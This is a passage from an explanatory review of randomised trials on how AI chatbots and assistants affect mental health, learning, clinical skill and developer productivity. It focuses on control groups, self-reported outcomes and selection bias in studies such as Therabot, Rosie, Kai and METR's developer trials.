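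Personalisation raised the share who followed the advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. It improved well-being compared with advice from a chatbot given no personal details, but not compared with talking about hobbies. Luettgau and colleagues think personal details probably offset some of the discomfort of discussing a problem. A company that compared only the two kinds of advice could have reported that personalisation improved well-being.

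People who followed the advice improved by 0.11 more than people who didn't, but the same gap was 0.17 in the hobby group, so the difference may not be due to the advice itself. Acting on almost any suggestion may do people good. It is at least as likely that people who are ready to change something both act on suggestions and start feeling better, or that people eager to please the researchers report both. The trial can't separate these explanations because it randomised the conversation, not the decision to act on it.

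The Institute's trial also cannot show whether talking to GPT-4o is better than not talking to it, because every participant talked to it. Well-being rose after the hobby chats, then fell back to roughly where it had started. *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025) had a comparison group that wrote in a journal instead of using a chatbot. People were happier after discussing a topic with the chatbot than after writing about it, but the study measured momentary happiness, and the Institute's results give reason to doubt that the increase lasts.

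The largest limitation is that participants had only one session. People who rely on a chatbot for advice return to it for months, and it may remember what they told it. The cases that have caused the most alarm, including psychotic episodes and suicides, involved people in distress and often long, intense use. The Institute did not study that kind of use, for ethical reasons, and it also filtered the chatbot's replies. Without the filter, 22 participants, just under 1%, would have received at least one potentially harmful message.

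In every group, including the hobby control group, roughly 6% to 8% of participants got noticeably worse on short screening tests for depression or anxiety over the following weeks. Without the control group, it would have been easy to blame the advice for those cases.

### A year with a chatbot for new mothers

*Generative AI Chatbot Shows No Postpartum Mental Health Benefit* (Gallagher, 2026) reports on a trial of Rosie, a chatbot that answers questions about pregnancy, parenting and child development. The trial, published by Norell and colleagues in *JAMA Network Open*, followed 400 people from racial and ethnic minority groups in the United States for 12 months. All were pregnant or had a baby under six months old. Half got Rosie and the other half got a monthly children's book.

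The books were an active control, something given to the comparison group that lacks the ingredient under test. This gives people a reason to stay in the study and makes it less likely that one group feels left out. But an active control can also have its own effects. A parent who reads to a baby every evening may feel better for it, and the control group could also contact the study's staff. Norell and colleagues acknowledge that this may have narrowed the difference between the groups.

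After a year, anxiety and depression scores differed little between the groups. The researchers measured anxiety with the GAD-7 (0 to 21) and depression with the PHQ-9 (0 to 27), where higher scores are worse. The Rosie group scored 0.10 points higher on anxiety (95% confidence interval −0.77 to 0.96) and 0.23 points lower on depression (−1.05 to 0.59).

Most participants had few symptoms at the start, with median scores of 2 for anxiety and 3 for depression. Even a perfect treatment could have lowered the depression score of half the participants by no more than three points. A question-and-answer service also seems unlikely to relieve depression. Attendance at postnatal check-ups seems a fairer test, since a chatbot can remind people to go and explain why it matters. Attendance was no better with Rosie (ratio 0.96, 0.92 to 1.01). The narrow interval suggests that most people in both groups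 went anyway.

In the Rosie group, 98.4% of participants asked at least one question, so the result can't be explained by people simply not using the chatbot. However, the researchers paid them 50 cents a question, up to $45. Gallagher contrasts the trial with an earlier project at a Philadelphia hospital, in which nearly all of the 290 new mothers who were given a text-message service interacted with it. That project measured engagement and satisfaction, and Rosie would probably also have looked like a success on those measures alone.

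### What a waiting list cannot separate

The best-known positive result comes from Therabot, a chatbot that researchers at Dartmouth College trained on simulated therapy sessions. Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau's *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* used adverts on Meta's platforms to recruit 210 adults with significant symptoms of depression or anxiety, or a high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers gave 106 of them Therabot straight away and put 104 on a waiting list for eight weeks. Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) reports that users received daily prompts for the first four weeks and spent an average of about six hours with the chatbot.

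| Average fall in depression score | Therabot | Waiting list | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 4 weeks | 6.13 | 2.63 | 3.50 |
| After 8 weeks | 7.93 | 4.22 | 3.71 |

People tend to join a depression trial when they feel especially bad, and many then improve with or without treatment. The waiting-list group improved by about 2.6 points, so about that much of the Therabot group's 6.13-point improvement would probably have happened anyway. A before-and-after study with no control group would have counted all 6.13 points as Therabot's effect.

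The remaining 3.5 points still combine several effects. Therabot's users got therapeutic techniques, but they also got a daily reminder to think about how they were feeling, replies to their messages, and the hope that comes with starting a treatment. People on the waiting list got none of these. They also knew that help was coming in eight weeks, which may have led some of them to put off looking for it elsewhere. If so, being on the list left them worse off than they would have been outside the trial, and the 3.5 points overstate the chatbot's benefit.

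Different control groups remove different parts of this bundle:

| Is this part of the measured difference? | Waiting list | Usual care | Active control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery that would have happened anyway | No | No | No |
| Techniques and information from the chatbot | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Attention and reminders | Yes | Mostly | Less, if well matched |
| Hope of improving | Yes | Mostly | Less, if well matched |
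| Harm from being told to wait | Yes | No | No |

Someone deciding whether to offer Therabot to people who would otherwise get nothing doesn't need to know which part of it works, because attention and reminders are part of the product. The main problem for that decision is the one in the last row, since participants may put off other help when researchers promise them a chatbot, and people outside a trial have no such reason to wait. Someone who wants to know whether the therapeutic training matters needs a different comparator, such as an ordinary chatbot with the same reminders. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar pilot, which randomised 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ChatGPT or questionnaires only.

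*Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent* describes a trial of the chatbot Wysa among patients in London who were already waiting for talking therapy on the National Health Service. Depression scores changed by an average of 2.62 points with Wysa and 2.59 without it. Waiting was the usual care for these patients, so this is the comparison a health service would want, but the trial was far too small. The researchers invited 625 people, randomised 76 and lost touch with 30. Because only 46 people remained and their scores varied widely, the estimated difference is uncertain by about three points either way, and the trial can't rule out a benefit nearly as large as Therabot's.

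The waiting-list comparator probably explains some of the difference between Therabot's success and Rosie's failure, but Therabot's users were much more depressed to begin with, and it was built to treat them. Rosie's trial also lasted a year, while Therabot's lasted eight weeks. Nobody knows how much of the 3.5 points would remain after a year, or against a better-matched control group. Reviews that average such trials don't help much unless they separate the trials by comparator. *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that earlier reviews have often combined different comparators.

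### A chatbot against group therapy

A trial with Israeli students had both a waiting list and a human treatment. Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, in *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, randomised 995 distressed students to a chatbot called Kai, to weekly group therapy or to a waiting list, for 12 weeks. A later article that appears to cover the same trial, Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues' *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators* (2026), analyses 977 students and gives the average scores in each group:

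| | Anxiety before | Anxiety after | Depression before | Depression after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kai | 7.22 | 6.31 | 7.64 | 6.72 |
| Group therapy | 7.47 | 8.65 | 8.15 | 7.88 |
| Waiting list | 7.50 | 8.66 | 7.91 | 8.90 |

Kai beat the waiting list by about 2.1 points on anxiety, and more than half of that gap arose because anxiety rose in the waiting-list group. That part of the gap can still be a benefit of Kai, because the control group shows what would have happened without the chatbot. If students were heading for a difficult few months, keeping their anxiety steady is an achievement. The trial ran from April to October 2025, which included exams and Israel's war with Iran in June. A before-and-after study would have understated Kai's benefit, although it would have overstated the benefit in the Therabot trial.

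The result against group therapy is stranger, because anxiety rose just as much among students who attended therapy as among those who got nothing. Disappointment at having to wait can't explain the rise in the therapy groups, since those students weren't waiting. The simplest explanation is that the therapy had no effect on anxiety. Each group had about 20 members and met for 90 minutes a week, so each student would have had about four and a half minutes to speak if everyone spoke equally. The chatbot's advantage over a treatment that did no better than a waiting list is weak evidence that a chatbot can compete with good therapy.

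Depression provides a better test because group therapy did help with it. Kai lowered depression scores by 1.91 points more than the waiting list, but by only 0.65 points more than group therapy (−1.30 to −0.01 as a change in score), an effect two-thirds smaller. The difference between Kai and group therapy did not meet the researchers' stricter threshold for significance.

Even this comparison does not isolate the effect of the therapeutic content. Students spent similar amounts of time on each treatment, about 82 minutes a week with Kai and 90 minutes in a single weekly session of the other. But Kai was available at any hour, sent reminders and adapted to the individual. Shoshani and colleagues accept that these features may account for some of its advantage.

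HCPLive identifies Anat Shoshani, the lead author, as chief psychologist at Kai's maker. The trial's safeguards against bias included an independent assistant who handled the randomisation and analysts who didn't know which group was which. But the researchers registered the trial on 12 May 2025, about a month after they began collecting data. A repeat by people with no stake in Kai would be very useful, though neither Shoshani's role nor the late registration makes the result wrong.

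### Outcomes that people report themselves

Almost every outcome in these trials is self-reported. This is hard to avoid when measuring well-being, and often appropriate, since people know best whether they feel low. But as in the scribe trials, participants know what they received, and those who hoped the chatbot would help may rate the same week slightly more favorably.

Asking people whether a treatment helped them is even less reliable. In the Israeli trial, 91.1% of the students in group therapy said the sessions were helpful, although their average anxiety score had gone up. In the Institute's trial, people in the advice and hobby groups gave similar answers when asked whether following the advice had made them feel better. A survey of the advice groups alone would have found many satisfied users, but it would not have shown that chatting about a hobby such as gardening would have satisfied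 them just as much. This problem is more serious for companies that reward flattering answers because users prefer them.

A chatbot can also change what people notice. Among participants who were pregnant when they joined the Rosie trial, those with the chatbot reported 40% more pregnancy complications after a year (ratio 1.40, 1.02 to 1.92). Norell and colleagues treat this result cautiously, because it didn't appear when they analysed all the time points together and may be due to chance. They also suggest that Rosie may have made people more aware of symptoms, in which case a helpful service would look harmful. Medical records could help show whether complications really increased. They would also be a better source for emergency visits, which participants had to remember and report.

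Participants who drop out can also bias a trial's results. The Institute paid participants more for the second session than for the first and kept about 95% of them. In the Israeli trial, about 35% of each group was missing three months after treatment ended, according to Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults*. Equal losses reduce the concern about bias but don't remove it, because different kinds of students may have left each group. If students who got nothing from Kai left its group while students who found help elsewhere left another, the three-month comparison would overstate Kai's benefit.

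### Loneliness, dependence and heavy use

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), researchers from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab tested whether the way people use ChatGPT affects loneliness and dependence. They asked 981 adults to use it for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each participant to one of nine groups, which combined a mode (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) with a subject (personal topics, impersonal topics or anything the participant liked). They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

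The revised paper reports no significant effects of the assigned mode or subject on these outcomes. It also reports that people who spent more time with ChatGPT ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, whichever group they were in. The trial randomised mode and subject, but participants chose how much time to spend, so the second result is a correlation and doesn't show that heavy use makes people lonely.

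Lonely people may use chatbots more, as they did in the Israeli trial, where the loneliest students wrote about 2,490 words a week to Kai and the least lonely wrote about 1,217. Adjusting for how lonely people were at the start solves only part of this problem. Someone whose relationship ends in the second week may become lonelier and start using ChatGPT in the evenings, and the data would look the same as if ChatGPT had caused the loneliness.

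An earlier version of the paper reported that voice seemed better than text for light users and that the advantage faded with heavy use. The researchers randomly assigned the mode, but participants chose how long to use it after they knew which one they had, so splitting the groups by usage loses the balance that randomisation created. For example, if all sorts of people enjoy long sessions with an expressive voice but only the loneliest persist with text, heavy text users will be lonelier than heavy voice users even if the mode itself has no effect on loneliness.

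The correlations with usage don't even agree with one another:

| Trial | What went with heavier use | What the randomised comparison found |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and MIT | More loneliness and dependence | No significant difference between modes or subjects |
| Rosie | More anxiety, but longer sleep | No difference in anxiety or sleep |
| Kai | Larger falls in anxiety and depression | Less anxiety than with therapy or waiting |

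In the Rosie trial, worried parents may have asked more questions. In the Kai trial, students who felt better may have kept writing because it was working. The chatbots and their users also differed, so heavy use could itself help some people and harm others. These figures can't show whether heavy use had different effects in the two trials or different kinds of people became heavy users.

Fang and colleagues had no group without ChatGPT, so their trial didn't test whether using it at all makes people more or less lonely. A chatbot designed for well-being might do better than a general one. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a randomised trial of the Flourish app, reports that users felt less lonely and closer to their community over a semester. The result is encouraging for Flourish, but it doesn't carry over to heavy users of ChatGPT.

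To learn how heavy use affects people, researchers would have to randomise the amount of use. They could recruit people who already use a chatbot for hours a day and ask a random half to cut down for a month. Some would refuse to join and others wouldn't keep to the limit, and those are probably the people whose dependence is most worrying.

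## Studies that test people after the AI is taken away

When someone uses an AI assistant to learn, the outcome is what they can later do without it. Their work with the assistant is only a proxy metric for that, because a pupil who copies every answer from a chatbot can get full marks for homework and learn nothing. The finished task may be the outcome for someone who only needs it done.

To measure how AI affects people's skills, researchers randomly assign them to practise with or without it, then give everyone the same test with no AI. Ideally they test everyone again weeks later, since people forget some of what they learn. The difference between the groups' test scores is the effect on skill. Scores during practice also reflect whatever the AI contributed.

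### Better practice, worse exams

The best-known experiment of this kind is *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), conducted at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023. It randomly assigned nearly a thousand students, by class, to practise mathematics in one of three ways. One group used GPT-4 through an ordinary chat window, another used a version that gave teacher-designed hints and withheld the answers, and the third had no AI. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports that about fifty classes took part, over four 90-minute sessions. All the students also took an exam without AI.

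| Compared with no AI | Grades in practice | Grades in the unaided exam |
|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower (−0.19 SD) |
| Chatbot with hints | 127% higher | About the same (−0.01 SD) |

The figures in standard deviations (SD) come from *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), which also cites a median effect of 0.10 SD across 747 education trials. Compared with that median, a loss of 0.19 SD is substantial. It amounts to about five points out of 100, because the exam was hard and the group without AI averaged only about 31.

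Judged by practice grades, the plain chatbot looked much better than no AI, but students who used it learned less. Bastani and colleagues think students used it as a "crutch". The other version, which withheld answers and added teachers' hints, removed nearly all of the harm, but its users still learned no more than students with no AI, even though it more than doubled their practice grades. Because this version made both changes, the experiment can't show which mattered more. Asking the students wouldn't have revealed the problem either, because those who used AI were too optimistic about what they had learned, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online journal.

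### Why the same kind of chatbot can also help

Contractor and Reyes got the opposite result with 211 American undergraduates. The students had up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Only some could use ChatGPT. On an unaided test straight afterwards, the AI group scored 7.2 percentage points higher (0.28 SD). A week later it was still 3.9 points ahead (0.21 SD), though this fell just short of statistical significance (P = 0.068).

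Part of the immediate gain may come from cheating, because students in the AI group broke the test rules more often. Leaving out the rule-breakers lowers the estimate to between 0.15 and 0.27 SD, depending on the method used to identify them. Nobody broke the rules in the second session.

The researchers offer a simple model that could account for both experiments. A student's knowledge is

K = (θᵣ + τ)r + θ_w w

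where r is effort spent reading and searching, w is effort spent writing, θᵣ and θ_w are how much each unit of effort teaches, and τ is the extra that reading teaches when an AI can explain things. Students make an effort partly because they want to know the material and partly because they want a good essay. If the AI writes the essay, the second reason disappears, so they read less as well as write less.

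With all the other parameters set to 1, a student without AI ends up with 5 units of knowledge. If AI makes reading 20% more productive, a student who still writes the essay reaches 5.9 units, while one who leaves the essay to the AI reaches only 2.4. The AI would have to double how much students learn from reading for the second student to match the one without AI.

The chat logs weakly support this explanation. Students who had ChatGPT do the work handed in much better essays than the control group (1.50 SD), but their unaided essays a week later were no better (−0.14 SD). These students were only 9% of those who used the AI, or about seven people, and they chose to use it that way.

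Spending less time on the work may matter as much as delegating it to AI. Both groups of undergraduates had the same 35 minutes, whereas a student at home can finish early and stop. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) examines millions of interactions on a commercial mathematics platform over almost three years after ChatGPT's release, and reports that students spent less time on problems and learned less from them. It compares problems that AI could easily solve with problems it couldn't, and supervised with unsupervised work, so it is weaker evidence than a randomised trial. However, it does cover the effect of students finishing early, which a fixed time limit removes.

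Across 14 other experiments that compared AI with no AI, Contractor and Reyes calculate an average gain of 0.19 SD on unaided tests (0.08 to 0.29). So the Turkish loss isn't typical, although many of the experiments were small. But a gap between assisted and unaided results does recur. Programming students in Munich did better on an exercise with AI but no better on the test that followed. Children learning Python did 1.67 SD better than the others while training with AI, but about the same once it was taken away (−0.05 SD). A week later they may have been ahead on one task (0.41 SD), but with 69 children the estimate is very uncertain. Chen, Judicke and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI alone may not be enough*, studied 148 students on a university course in mathematical proof and found that an AI tutor raised homework scores but had no significant effect on exam scores.

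### Keeping a human tutor involved

An AI can also help students who don't use it themselves. *Tutor CoPilot* (2024) describes a trial in which an AI suggested to human tutors what they might say next during a lesson. Their students were 4 percentage points more likely to master the lesson's topic. The trial wasn't designed to measure end-of-year scores, but the researchers roughly calculated that a full year of such tutoring might raise them by 0.024 SD. That is a tiny gain, but the tool cost only about $20 per tutor per year. The tutors are the ones who might come to depend on the AI, so a test for dependence would have to take it away from them.

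*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), from Google's LearnLM team and the mathematics platform Eedi, tested an AI that wrote messages to students, with a human tutor checking each one before the student saw it. The trial randomised each tutoring session for 165 students at five British secondary schools, so the same student could have the AI one day and a human the next. After AI sessions, students solved problems from the next topic 66.2% of the time, compared with 60.7% after sessions with a human alone. Stanford SCALE's *Two Emerging Strategies for Using AI in Tutoring* reports that the figure was 56% for students who got only pre-written hints, and that the tutors approved 76.4% of the AI's messages with little or no editing.

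Success on the next topic is a better measure than success on the problem the tutor has just explained. But students switched between conditions, so the trial could not measure what any of them gained over a term. Human tutors may also have picked up ideas from the AI and used them in their own sessions. *Bridging the Gap*, a larger trial planned for the 2026–27 school year, could answer more of these questions. It will randomise about 236 classes with 5,900 students and use a standardised mathematics test.

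### School trials in 2026

Three trials reported in 2026 lasted from four weeks to two years:

| Trial | Comparator | Final test | Effect in SD (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medly, England, 4 weeks | Students' own revision | Short test modelled on the GCSE, a national exam | 0.33 (0.18 to 0.48) |
| Gemini, Sierra Leone, 8 weeks | Standard lessons | Test built by an outside company | 0.26 (0.03 to 0.49) |
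| Khanmigo, Tennessee, 2 years | Usual remedial teaching | The district's regular test | 0.06 per school year (about −0.01 to 0.13) |

The effects get smaller as the trials get longer and the tests become less similar to what students practised. Three trials in different countries can't establish that pattern, but we would expect it if short trials with tests that closely match the practice material overstate a product's benefits.

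Medly is an AI tutor for science that marks written answers against exam-board criteria. Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation*, asked students to spend half an hour a week either on Medly or on revision of their choice. The comparison is fair, since several control classes used other digital platforms. The main weakness is that only 644 of the 929 students who started took the final test, and more were missing from the control group (33.2%) than from the Medly group (27.7%). Another weakness is that an AI marked the tests, though teachers checked the marks and could change them.

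*Teaching with Gemini* (Google and Fab AI, 2026) describes the Sierra Leone trial, in which teachers used Google's chatbot in half of their mathematics lessons. Students worked in pairs on a shared device, and the teacher then led a discussion. Teachers in both groups had the same training, so training doesn't explain the difference between them. But the classes with AI also got devices and a new lesson format, so the 0.26 SD effect can't be attributed to the chatbot alone. Students who were already strong gained considerably more than weaker ones.

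The largest of these trials, *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026), took place in 18 middle schools. Pupils who were behind in mathematics practised on Khan Academy, an online learning platform, with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, one click away. The gain was clearer in the second year (0.08 SD) than in the first (0.02 SD), but the difference between the years was not statistically significant. The gain was also about what earlier research would predict from the same amount of Khan Academy practice without AI.

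The AI may have contributed little because pupils rarely used it. The median pupil sent Khanmigo a message in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake, and 14.5% of all messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Yet 96% of pupils had tried it at least once, so a count of users would have suggested that uptake was high.

Results from official exams are scarcer. Oreopoulos and Low plan to add Tennessee's state exam once the scores are final. The clearest result so far comes from Nigeria, where Contractor and Reyes found that students who practised English with a chatbot scored 0.21 SD higher on their school's regular end-of-term exam. Teachers guided these after-school sessions, so some of the gain may come from extra English lessons. In China, AI feedback on physics homework had small and statistically unclear effects on an end-of-term exam (0.03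 to 0.21 SD).

A rigorous final exam can't show whether an AI assistant helps people learn unless the study has the right comparison group. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a trial in Taipei in which 1,047 high-school students took a supervised programming exam with no devices in the room. But both groups had used the same chatbot and differed only in how the software chose their practice problems. *StudentBench* (2026) compared an hour with an AI tutor to an hour with a human tutor for students preparing for the GRE, an American graduate admissions test. Both groups improved equally, but they took the final test at the end of the same session.

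### Doctors who may be losing a skill

Relying on AI risks keeping students from acquiring a skill and causing experts to lose one they have. The most discussed evidence of this loss among experts concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Doctors who find adenomas in more of their patients tend to have fewer who later develop cancer, so the detection rate is a reasonable surrogate endpoint.

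Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared examinations done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before the software arrived with those done in the three months after. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the same 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for other factors, the odds ratio was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89).

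The study wasn't randomised, and the review lists a trend over time, the season and a different mix of patients as other possible explanations for the decline. The mix does matter. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports that doctors in Norway found polyps of at least 5 mm in 56% of patients attending for follow-up of earlier polyps or cancer, but in only 30% of patients with symptoms. If the Polish patients were similar, the share attending for follow-up would have had to drop by about 22 percentage points to produce the whole decline. That seems a lot for a few months, and the decline remained after adjustment. Case mix alone probably doesn't explain the decline, but a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other changes at the clinics.

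Pedersen and colleagues followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it, and after they lost it again:

| Patients with a polyp of at least 5 mm | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate afterwards differed significantly from its rate before. The less experienced doctors' apparent improvement is misleading, because three doctors who had been among those with lower detection rates in the group did only 14 to 25 examinations each in the last phase. Once the analysis allows for differences between doctors, the odds ratio is 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34).

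This result conflicts less with the Polish study than it seems to. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio was 0.93, and its interval (0.76 to 1.12) overlaps the Polish one, so both studies are compatible with a modest loss. The Norwegian doctors had also stopped using AI altogether, while the Polish doctors were still using it for other patients. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may wear off once the AI is gone. The less experienced doctors also gained about 17 months of practice between the first and last phases, which could have hidden some loss. A trial could separate these possibilities by giving AI to a random half of a large group of doctors, then having both halves work without it.

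### If the tool is always there

Losing unaided skill hardly matters when people want only the finished work and the tool is reliable and nearly always available. Few people worry that calculators have made them slower at long division, and a doctor with an AI scribe probably loses little by becoming slower at typing notes.

When the tool is available only some of the time, the answer depends on the numbers. Suppose it improves results by g points when it is on, and its users have become l points worse when it is off. If it is on in a share a of cases, it helps on average only when

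a × g > (1 − a) × l, or a > l / (g + l)

If, as a pure illustration, doctors gained 7.6 points with the AI, as the less experienced Norwegian doctors did, and lost 6 points without it, as the Polish doctors did, the AI would have to be on in more than 44% of examinations to do more good than harm. The experienced Norwegian doctors found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so for them any loss of skill would be a net loss.

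Even when an AI tool is always available, users need skills of their own if they have to catch its mistakes. Bastani and colleagues make this point about generative AI in general, and the Kenyan clinical officers are a good example, since they had to recognise the few alerts that were unsafe or inappropriate. As models make fewer errors, this becomes a weaker reason for everyone to keep practising routine algebra. It is still a strong reason to practise skills where errors are rare but serious and a person is supposed to notice them.

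The reply is weakest for schools. Children learn fractions partly to prepare for algebra, and a pupil who can do fractions only with a chatbot may not follow the next lesson even with the chatbot open. An unaided test in school therefore measures either the outcome itself or something very close to it.

The evidence on people learning a job is mixed. Contractor and Reyes cite a study of software developers who learned an unfamiliar programming library with AI and then scored substantially worse on an unaided test. In another study, an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. If that holds more widely, a firm's output could rise for years before the firm discovered that its junior staff weren't ready to replace the people who check their work.

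## Trials at work and the loss of the no-AI control group

Most students will sit a short test without AI, but few workers want to give it up for months, and an employer that has paid for an assistant rarely wants half its staff to do without. Researchers can ask less of workers by randomising tasks instead of people, so that everyone uses AI on some tasks and not on others. In 2025 this design produced the best-known result on AI and programming, but within a year a growing share of programmers were unwilling to do even some of their tasks without AI.

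### Randomising tasks instead of people

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, used the design with 16 developers who maintain large, publicly available software projects. The researchers work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Each developer listed real jobs that needed doing, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided, job by job, whether the developer could use AI. The effect is

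S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI forbidden) − 1

so an S of −0.2 means that tasks took 20% less time with AI.

Every developer does some tasks with AI and some without, so a fast programmer lowers the average completion time for both, and a small group of people can give a usable answer. Developers also described each task before it was randomly assigned, so knowing whether they could use AI didn't affect how they divided their work. If the researchers had instead counted tasks finished per week, a developer who split one job into three while using AI would have looked three times as productive.

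The estimand covers only tasks that people already meant to do, so it leaves out work they take on because AI makes it easier. Developers can also apply what they learn from an AI to the tasks they do without it, much as the Kenyan clinical officers learned from their alerts.

### Slower with AI, and convinced of the opposite

The developers completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each. With AI allowed, tasks took 19% longer (2% to 39%). The raw averages differed by 34%, but random assignment had put slightly harder tasks in the AI group, judging by the developers' own forecasts, and the analysis corrected for this.

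Before starting, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20%. They predicted fairly well which tasks would take longest (correlations of about 0.6), but someone who finishes a task with AI never finds out how long it would have taken without it, which is the fundamental problem that Holland described.

Doctors also have difficulty judging how much time AI saves them. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026) describes a study of 252 physicians with AI scribes. Of these, 86.5% thought they were spending less time on notes, but their impressions bore no clear relation to the measured change. People can also underestimate the gain. In another trial from the same paper, freelance programmers finished a standard task 56% faster with AI but estimated their gain at about 35%. So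 researchers can't correct self-reports by subtracting a fixed amount.

The 19% result is dated, since the developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are now several generations old. The projects were ones they had worked on for an average of five years. Becker and colleagues warned at the time that the result might be different with unfamiliar code or later models.

### When people withhold the tasks AI helps most

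METR started a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported the results in February:

| | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero. METR still thinks that AI was probably speeding developers up by then, and that the trial understates the speedup. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50,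 which probably discouraged participation too.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take four hours without AI. With AI, seven would take 3.8 hours each and the other three would take one hour each. The developer is unwilling to do those three without AI and leaves them out of the trial.

| | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten tasks | 40 | 29.6 | −26% |
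| The seven submitted | 28 | 26.6 | −5% |

Randomisation works here, and 5% is the correct saving for the seven tasks, but it is far too low for the developer's job as a whole. The error is smaller if only four developers in ten withhold such tasks and the rest submit everything, in which case the trial measures a saving of 19%.

Nobody timed the tasks missing from METR's trial, so the size of the bias is unknown. The blogger TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, finds a 6% speed-up across the released data, and 12% on tasks that developers expected AI to shorten by at least an hour. If half the data are missing and resemble the most favourable tasks and developers, the overall speed-up would be about 20%. TFD presents this estimate only as a rough illustration. It would be too low if the withheld tasks were unlike any that developers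 submitted, as a task that AI shortens from 20 hours to two may well be.

Two other problems probably hide some of the benefit. Some developers were less likely to finish a task when the coin toss ruled out AI, and one finished none of these tasks. If people abandoned the longest ones, the average time without AI came out too short. Others did something else while AI agents worked through a task on their own. A developer who finishes two tasks this way in the same hour may record an hour for each.

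Selection also affected the first trial. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant recalls not wanting to risk being assigned "no AI" on tasks that felt important or daunting. The change from +19% to −18% therefore can't be attributed to better models alone. Developers had also gained practice with AI, the tools worked differently, and more developers were choosing their tasks with the random assignment in mind.

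### METR's six alternatives

METR lists six other ways to study the question. Two of them keep a group that works on its own projects without AI. Shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay might persuade reluctant developers to join, but would give them little time to adapt how they work. Randomly assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing would stop people from picking tasks. But the keenest AI users would be even more likely to refuse, and the comparison would be less precise because developers differ so much.

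A third option is to give everyone the same task, so that participants cannot withhold tasks from the study. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) did this with 96 Google engineers and estimated that AI cut the time taken by about 21%, with a wide confidence interval. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports a small randomised experiment in which people tried to reproduce the results of 20 research papers from their code. Working with an AI agent more than halved the time. The true gain was probably larger, because a fifth of the sessions without AI reached the three-hour limit unfinished. However, researchers choose the tasks, and a task that suits AI unusually well will exaggerate how much AI helps in an ordinary working week.

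The other three options don't use a no-AI group. One is to test what agents can do alone, which measures the model but not its effect on anyone's work. Another is to use records of ordinary use. METR (2026) did this with 5,305 transcripts from seven of its staff. An AI judge estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the same output, and METR divided that by the time staff had spent. The estimated speedups ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times. METR treats them as soft upper bounds, partly because staff would never have done some of the work without AI.

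The last option is a questionnaire. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. Their median estimate of how much AI increased the value of their work was lower, at 1.4 to 2 times depending on the wording of the question. METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, reported the smallest gains in value. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

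### Activity and value

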